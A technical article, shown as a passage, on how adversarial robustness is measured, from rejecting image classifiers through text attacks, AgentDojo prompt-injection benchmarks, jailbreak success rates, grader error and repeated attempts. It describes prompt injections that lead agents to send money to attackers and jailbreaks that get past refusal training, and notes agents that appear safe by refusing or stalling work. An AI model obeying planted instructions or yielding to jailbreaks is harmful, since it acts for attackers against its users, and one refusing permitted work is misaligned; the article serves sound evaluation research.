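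| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training: false positive rate | Robust error | Gap | CCAT: false positive rate | Robust error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 47.6% | 62.7% | 15.1 | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.06 | 78.6% | 93.7% | 15.1 | 83.9% | 92.4% | 8.5 |
| L2, ε = 2 | 83.3% | 98.4% | 15.1 | 43.7% | 52.2% | 8.5 |
| L1, ε = 24 | 83.3% | 98.4% | 15.1 | 50.3% | 58.8% | 8.5 |
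| L0, ε = 10 | 59.3% | 74.4% | 15.1 | 14.4% | 23.0% | 8.6 |
| Border | 63.6% | 78.7% | 15.1 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 8.7 |

At ε = 0.06, adversarial training has a false positive rate 5.3 points lower than CCAT's, but its robust error is 1.3 points higher.

The gap between the measures is almost the same for every attack, whether CCAT's false positive rate is 14% or 84%. Let $A$ be the number of correctly classified images that the attack turns into accepted errors, $M$ the number of clean mistakes that the model accepts, and $R$ the number of rejected clean mistakes that the attack gets accepted. If both measures use the same denominator $D$, then

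$$\text{robust error}-\text{false positive rate}=\frac{A+M+R}{D}-\frac{A}{D}=\frac{M+R}{D}$$

$M$ doesn't depend on the attack, and $R$ is usually small, so the gap is roughly the model's clean error after thresholding. Stutz and colleagues report 15.1% for adversarial training in one table. For CCAT, they report 6.7% in one table and 8.7% in another, and the gap suggests 8.7% is right.

(A false positive rate would normally have only the successful attacks in its denominator. These figures appear to use all the images instead. An ordinary network in the same experiment had a robust error of 100% but a false positive rate of 93.0%, which makes sense only if the missing 7 points are its clean mistakes.)

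On SVHN, CCAT's gap varies a little more, at 3.6 points for both L-infinity attacks and 2.7 for the border attack. The images counted in $R$ probably explain the difference. CCAT's clean error is 2.9% if it has to answer and 2.1% if it can decline, so it rejects some of the clean images it misclassifies, and a strong attack can get those accepted again.

At ε = 0.06, adversarial training's advantage in false positive rate disappears once clean mistakes count, but CCAT's small lead in robust error could easily be chance. If the two results came from independent samples of 1,000 images, the 5.3-point difference in false positive rate would be about three times its standard error, while the 1.3-point difference in robust error would be only about 1.1 times. Both networks fail on more than nine images in ten at this budget, so neither is of much use.

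### A denominator that the attack can change

Plain robust test error always divides by $N$, but the thresholded version divides by a number that depends on what the model accepts, which the attacker can partly control.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and accepts all 80. It accepts 4 of its 20 mistakes and rejects the other 16. One attack produces accepted wrong answers on 20 of the 80 and never gets the 16 rejected images accepted. The measured error is

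$$\frac{4+20}{80+4}=28.6\%$$

Another attack breaks the same 20 images, but also alters the 16 rejected ones so that the model accepts them and labels them correctly. The error falls by almost five percentage points to 24/100, or 24%, even though the model gives as many accepted wrong answers as before. If the model had accepted the 16 with wrong labels instead, the error would have been 40%.

A drop this large is unlikely, because an attack designed to raise confidence in wrong labels will seldom produce right answers. But the example shows that the measured thresholded error can be too high, whereas the measured plain error of a deterministic model can be too low but never too high. The difference arises because the evaluator may miss altered images that the model would accept and label correctly, and those belong in the thresholded error's denominator. Stutz and colleagues therefore call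 their practical formula an upper bound, on the assumption that the attack is perfect. With an imperfect attack, the result can be wrong in either direction.

The 99% rule limits how small the denominator can be. If the model accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly, the denominator is at least $0.99(1-c)N$, where $c$ is the clean error without rejection. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, $c$ is 10.1%, so the denominator is at least about 890 out of 1,000. Its error of 68.4% at ε = 0.03 therefore means attacks produced accepted wrong answers on between 61% and 68% of all images. Publishing the numerator and denominator separately would remove this uncertainty.

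### Charging for rejected clean images

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) keeps all $N$ examples in the denominator. The model succeeds on an example only if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a model that rejects everything has an error of 100%. In the table of 1,000 images, the errors are all 162 clean mistakes, the 8 correct but rejected clean images, and the 330 accepted images that the attack caused the model to misclassify, for a total of 500, or 50%.

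With this definition, Tramèr proves a link between models that can reject and models that can't. If a model that can reject has a robust error of β at budget ε, someone could build from it a classifier that always answers and has a plain robust error of at most β at ε/2. The construction is short:

1. Give the input to the original model. If the model accepts it, return that label.
2. If the model rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the model accepts, and return the label of that one.

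When the original model passes on a clean image and an attacker moves that image by up to ε/2, the search always finds an input the model accepts, because the model accepts the clean image, which lies within ε/2 of the moved one. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, and the model correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance.

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the construction can't be used to build a better classifier, but Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known result at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

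The check doesn't prove that a detector fails, because a very slow classifier might really be that robust. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into this kind of robustness, and that the shortage seems to be in training data, which his construction doesn't increase. The check is therefore a good reason to attack a detector harder before believing the result.

### Charging for rejected small changes

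Tramèr's definition still lets the model reject an image after the slightest change without penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejections can have serious consequences. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption has succeeded.

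On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's definition. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some version that differed from the original by at most 0.02.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a number α between 0 and 1. For changes up to αε, both a wrong answer and a rejection are errors. For larger changes, up to ε, only an accepted wrong answer is. In symbols, with ⊥ for a rejection, an example counts as an error if

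$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]=1\quad\text{or}\quad\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]=1$$

Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's definition, where the only rejection counted as an error is that of the clean image. Setting α = 1 gives the plain definition, where every rejection is an error. The evaluator has to run two kinds of attack, one to find a rejected image close to the original and one to find an image anywhere in the budget that the model accepts but misclassifies.

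The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255. They set each threshold to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% |
| TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% |

CPR, the paper's own defence, rejects an image if a short PGD attack on it with a budget of about 1.4/255 changes the predicted label.

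CCAT's collapse follows from the way it learns. For an altered training image, the target confidence in the true label is

$$\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{10},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target is 41%. With a threshold near 0.6, as on SVHN, a network that had learned its targets perfectly would start to reject images at about 6% of the budget. The same design causes both the low error at α = 0 and the total failure at α = 0.05.

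The 100% figure applies only to attackers who can feed unrounded values to the network. At this budget, α = 0.05 means a change of 0.4/255, which is less than half of one brightness step and too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image. A change of one full step would presumably cause many rejections too, but that would need its own test.

The right α depends on how large the penalty for rejection is, so Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error for every α. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget, the total loss is the average height of this curve. Their own method, CPR, doesn't always give the lowest loss. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with a penalty that falls as the square of the remaining distance, TRADES had a loss of 0.075 with a plain confidence threshold and 0.130 with CPR, because CPR often rejects large changes that are easy to classify.

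They also prove, for two classes, a result that shows how much a model can gain from rejecting. Take any classifier and make it reject every input within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is now a number between 0 and 1. Its error at α is then at most the original classifier's plain robust error at the larger of $(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon$ and $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$. The best choice is $\delta=(1-\alpha)/2$, which makes both equal to

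$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

If rejecting altered images carries no penalty (α = 0), this is ε/2, which matches the factor of two that Tramèr found. The advantage shrinks as α grows and disappears at α = 1.

### Reporting rejections as a separate number

Errors and rejections can also be reported separately. Research on selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, usually reports accuracy on the accepted inputs together with coverage, the share of inputs accepted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows how accuracy changes with coverage as the threshold varies. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on adversarial example detection, likewise describes prediction quality and the share of inputs decided as measures to judge together.

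Coverage under attack needs to be measured in the worst case, just as accuracy is. An evaluator could report both the share of examples on which an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted and the share on which an attacker can force a rejection. For CCAT on MNIST, the first number would be moderate and the second above 99%. In a theoretical setting where an adversary chooses some of the inputs, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) aims for no misclassifications and sets a separate limit on the number of abstentions.

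*CHASE* (2026) goes further and treats some rejections as correct. In its tests, which involve no attacks, the model scores on an ambiguous input only by abstaining, and on any other input only by giving the right label. This scoring penalises both needless refusals and overconfident answers, but someone must know in advance which inputs are ambiguous. For attacked photographs, that would mean asking people whether they can still recognise each altered image. A model would then no longer lose points for declining to label the images people couldn't recognise.

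## The same count for text classifiers, language models and agents

TextAttack, a software library for testing models that classify text, prints the combined count and the attack-only count side by side. It includes 16 published attacks, most of which swap words or letters until the model changes its answer (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020, *TextAttack*). Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 change to an image that people can hardly see, so each attack has its own rules for which changes are allowed. DeepWordBug limits the number of character edits. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms and requires the new sentence to have a similar meaning, as scored by another model. These rules are the threat model, so results under DeepWordBug and TextFooler measure robustness to different kinds of changes, even for the same classifier.

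### Accuracy under attack for text

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* discusses a report on an attack tested on 200 film reviews. The attack, DeepWordBug, targets a neural network that classifies the reviews as positive or negative.

| Result | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Skipped, because the network was already wrong | 43 |
| Attack succeeded | 128 |
| Attack failed | 29 |

The report gives three percentages:

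- original accuracy is 157/200, or 78.5%;
- attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%;
- accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

Accuracy under attack is robust accuracy measured with a single attack. The 43 "skipped" reviews still count as errors in accuracy under attack, and only the success rate omits them. The robust test error is therefore (43 + 128)/200, or 85.5%.

A defence can improve one of the two counts without improving the other. Morris and colleagues trained one network normally and another on texts altered by TextFooler, then tested both with several attacks. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies.

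| Attack | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, TextFooler training | Success rate, normal | Success rate, TextFooler training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 61.85% | – | – |
| Pruthi | 59.01% | 52.60% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| HotFlip | 64.57% | 55.75% | 16.5% | 9.9% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 29.63% | 97.1% | 52.1% |

The special training lowered the success rate of all three attacks. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, so under Pruthi and HotFlip the specially trained network classifies fewer texts correctly than the normal one. Under TextFooler it classifies more texts correctly. That result matters more if the attacker can choose the attack, because TextFooler leaves the normal network with almost no correct answers.

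### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading email or making bank transfers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same simulated setting, which makes 629 cases. After each case runs, a program checks the outcome by inspecting the agent's output and the simulated accounts.

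The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and the attack has no side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack is the closest of the three to robust accuracy. If an agent can't do a task without an attack, it will usually fail under attack too, and the case counts as a failure. The match isn't exact, because an agent can fail the ordinary run and still succeed in the attacked one. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed the user's task in 33.86% of cases without an attack and 34.66% with one, whereas robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. To get an exact equivalent, an evaluator would first count a task as failed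 if the agent fails it without an attack.

The targeted success rate differs from the usual success rate for images in two ways. It divides by all cases, including those with tasks the agent can't do, and it ignores attacks that merely stop the agent from finishing its work. These are results for four of the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024:

| Model | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
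|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models but ranked ninth in tasks completed under attack. In at least 73.9% of cases, it achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they attempt to. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a lack of capability, and it may rise as the agent becomes more capable.

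AgentDojo can also combine several attacks on each case. Against GPT-4o, the best single wording of the injected message achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, and at least one of four wordings did so in 57.6%. With the four wordings combined, the share of cases in which the agent failed its user rose from 49.9% to 68.4%, leaving a utility of 31.6%.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow. The benign percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 629, not tasks out of 97, so the same task counts several times. The margin for Claude 3 Opus is ±3.7 points with 629 cases, but would be about ±9.4 with 97 independent tasks.

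### Low attack rates from agents that do little

A defence can also lower the attack rate by stopping the agent from working. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections tailored to the defence, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from less than 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. If ordinary failures count, the filtered agent's combined failure rate is at least 45.6%. The unfiltered agent's rate is about 20% at most, plus any tasks that an attack disrupted without reaching its goal. The newly generated attacks got past the filter in 8.2% of cases, so the fixed attacks failed partly because they were weak.

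*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result for a small Llama model on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. One trained version had an attack success rate of 0.00% and completed 28.18% of user tasks under attack. Another had a rate of 0.91% and completed 31.82%. The uncertainty ranges for task completion overlap, so the second version may not be better. But the first version's 0.00% attack success rate doesn't mean it works well, because it failed to complete more than seven in ten user tasks.

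Agents can also appear safe because they stop to ask questions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default instructions, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The experimenters then told it that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would hide fewer weaknesses. Asking first may be sensible for an agent with access to a bank account, but it makes the zero success rate hard to compare with the rate for an agent that acts immediately.

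Papers also differ in what they count as reaching the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* uses AgentDojo's strict check, which requires the agent to complete the goal with the right details, and separately counts attempts with wrong or missing details. *SecInfer* (2025) counts a success as soon as the agent calls the tool that the attacker named. It uses only AgentDojo's Slack tasks because its model did too poorly on the others. This avoids mistaking a weak model for a secure one, but the result covers only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

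### Harmful requests that need no attack

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a phishing website. Evaluators test this by sending harmful requests first unaltered and then with a jailbreak, an alteration meant to get past the refusal. A harmful request that the model answers without a jailbreak is the equivalent of a clean mistake.

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests as they stand. With one jailbreak it answers 15 of those 20 and 30 of the other 80. With a second it answers 10 of the 20 and 15 of the other 80, of which 5 are requests that the first jailbreak also unlocked. The two jailbreaks together unlock 40 requests that the model had refused. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

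| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over refused requests | 40/80 | 50% |
| New failures over all requests | 40/100 | 40% |
| Combined failure rate | (20 + 40)/100 | 60% |
| Average failure rate under the two jailbreaks | (45% + 25%)/2 | 35% |
| Drop from baseline | 80% safe − 65% safe | 15 points |

The combined rate measures the share of harmful requests that someone could get answered. The success rate on refused requests is useful for studying the jailbreaks themselves.

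Baseline failures can be a large part of the total. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise comparisons of attack success rates and discuss a test by Chu and colleagues in which models answered between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. If a model answers 31% of requests without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the jailbreak has worked on only 29 of every 69 requests the model had refused, or 42%, assuming that it still answers those it answered before.

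Many of those baseline failures were harmless requests that the model was right to answer. One of the 160 requests, for example, is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Including allowed requests is like having wrong labels in an image test set. It is better to check the requests before the test than to remove every request that the model answers at baseline, because that would hide real failures as well as removing the harmless requests.

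### A drop from baseline

MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its jailbreak benchmark around the drop. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, sent 1,200 requests to 39 models with published weights, first unaltered and then with a range of jailbreaks. They define

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{share safe without attack} - \text{share safe under attack}$$

On average, 79.89% of responses were safe without an attack and 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 19.8 points.

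A small gap doesn't imply a safe model. A model that gives a harmful answer to every request has a gap of zero, because an attack can't make it any worse. The results by type of harm show a milder version of this:

| Type of request | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 |

Sexual content has the smallest gap of the 12 categories but the lowest share of safe responses, both with and without an attack. Even hate, which has the largest gap, has a higher share in both conditions.

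The gap resembles the boundary error but also differs from it. It averages over the jailbreaks, so adding weak ones makes it smaller, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. A response that becomes safe under attack also cancels out one that becomes harmful. All but one of the jailbreaks raised the safety score of at least one model. The two published averages imply a combined failure rate of at least 39.9%, the share of harmful responses under attack, but calculating the exact figure requires the results for each request. Goel and colleagues say their score isn't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

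An image classifier that always answers "truck" has a high combined failure rate, but a language model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Graders that misjudge outputs

A program can check an image classifier's answer by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a paragraph of text is harmful requires judgment, and evaluators usually leave that to another language model. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos. They used a language model as the grader for one of their three datasets, even though the questions had right answers.

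Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected result is then

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a grader can make two equally safe systems appear different. Both systems give harmful responses half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's responses. But it catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system, so the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference in the grader's errors, so they recommend reporting those errors separately for each system and each type of attack. One published evaluation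 found that its graders often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

The MLCommons grader missed 17.1% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones, according to a check on a 921-item set that Goel and colleagues had altered with all their jailbreaks. If those rates held for the 39 models under attack, the measured 39.9% would correspond to a true rate of only

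$$\alpha = \frac{0.399-0.297}{0.829-0.297} \approx 19\%$$

The grader's error rates can't be the same for responses without an attack, because even perfectly safe models would then have a measured rate of 29.7%, and the average was 20.1%. The grader must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary responses, so false alarms could account for part of the 19.8-point gap even though both conditions used the same grader. Goel and colleagues consider the grader's accuracy too low for a full release of the benchmark, but good enough to place models in broad grades.

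### Success over k attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An average success rate for single attempts isn't enough to apply this formula, because $p$ may differ between requests. Suppose three models each give a harmful answer in 10% of single attempts. Model A has a 10% chance of doing so on every request. Model B has a 20% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the rest. Model C always gives a harmful answer to 10% of the requests and never to the rest. The table shows the share of requests to which each model gives a harmful answer at least once.

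| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

Applying the formula to the average gives model A's result, the highest possible for independent attempts. The more the chances differ between requests, the less repetition helps the attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in two Llama 2 models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success kept rising with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

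Reported rates often differ in $k$, the number of responses per request. Huang and colleagues compared the 89% success rate of their method, Generation Exploitation, with 31% for an older method, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%.

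They also tried plain repetition as an attack, sending the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' test to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with highly random sampling. The model answered 83% of them at least once, compared with 31% in Chu and colleagues' test with one try. The best jailbreak in that earlier test reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60% on this model. The two tests used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain repeats. The result also makes the baseline less clear-cut, because which requests a model "already answers without an attack" depends on how many times the evaluator asks.

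Counting success over many attempts is reasonable, since real attackers can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing rates that measure different things. For a fair comparison, they say, the underlying quantities must be comparable, which rules out comparing success in one try with success in 392, and the requests and grader must measure those quantities accurately.

### Attempts and attackers in recent results

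Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports its figures per attempt. Its November 2026 reports give the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. The last two columns apply the formula to these average chances, so their values are upper limits for repeated independent attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Up to, in 10 attempts | Up to, in 50 attempts |
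|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

An attacker who learns from failed attempts could exceed these limits. If the weaknesses are concentrated in a few requests, the true figures could be far lower.

The choice of denominator matters just as much in Gray Swan's public contests. In the one held in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and if every message had had the same 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Skill and effort evidently varied a great deal, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt across models.

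*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model reliably, which avoids having to choose $k$. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak that worked across requests and cost less than an estimated $14,000. A better attack could only lower the $14,000 figure.
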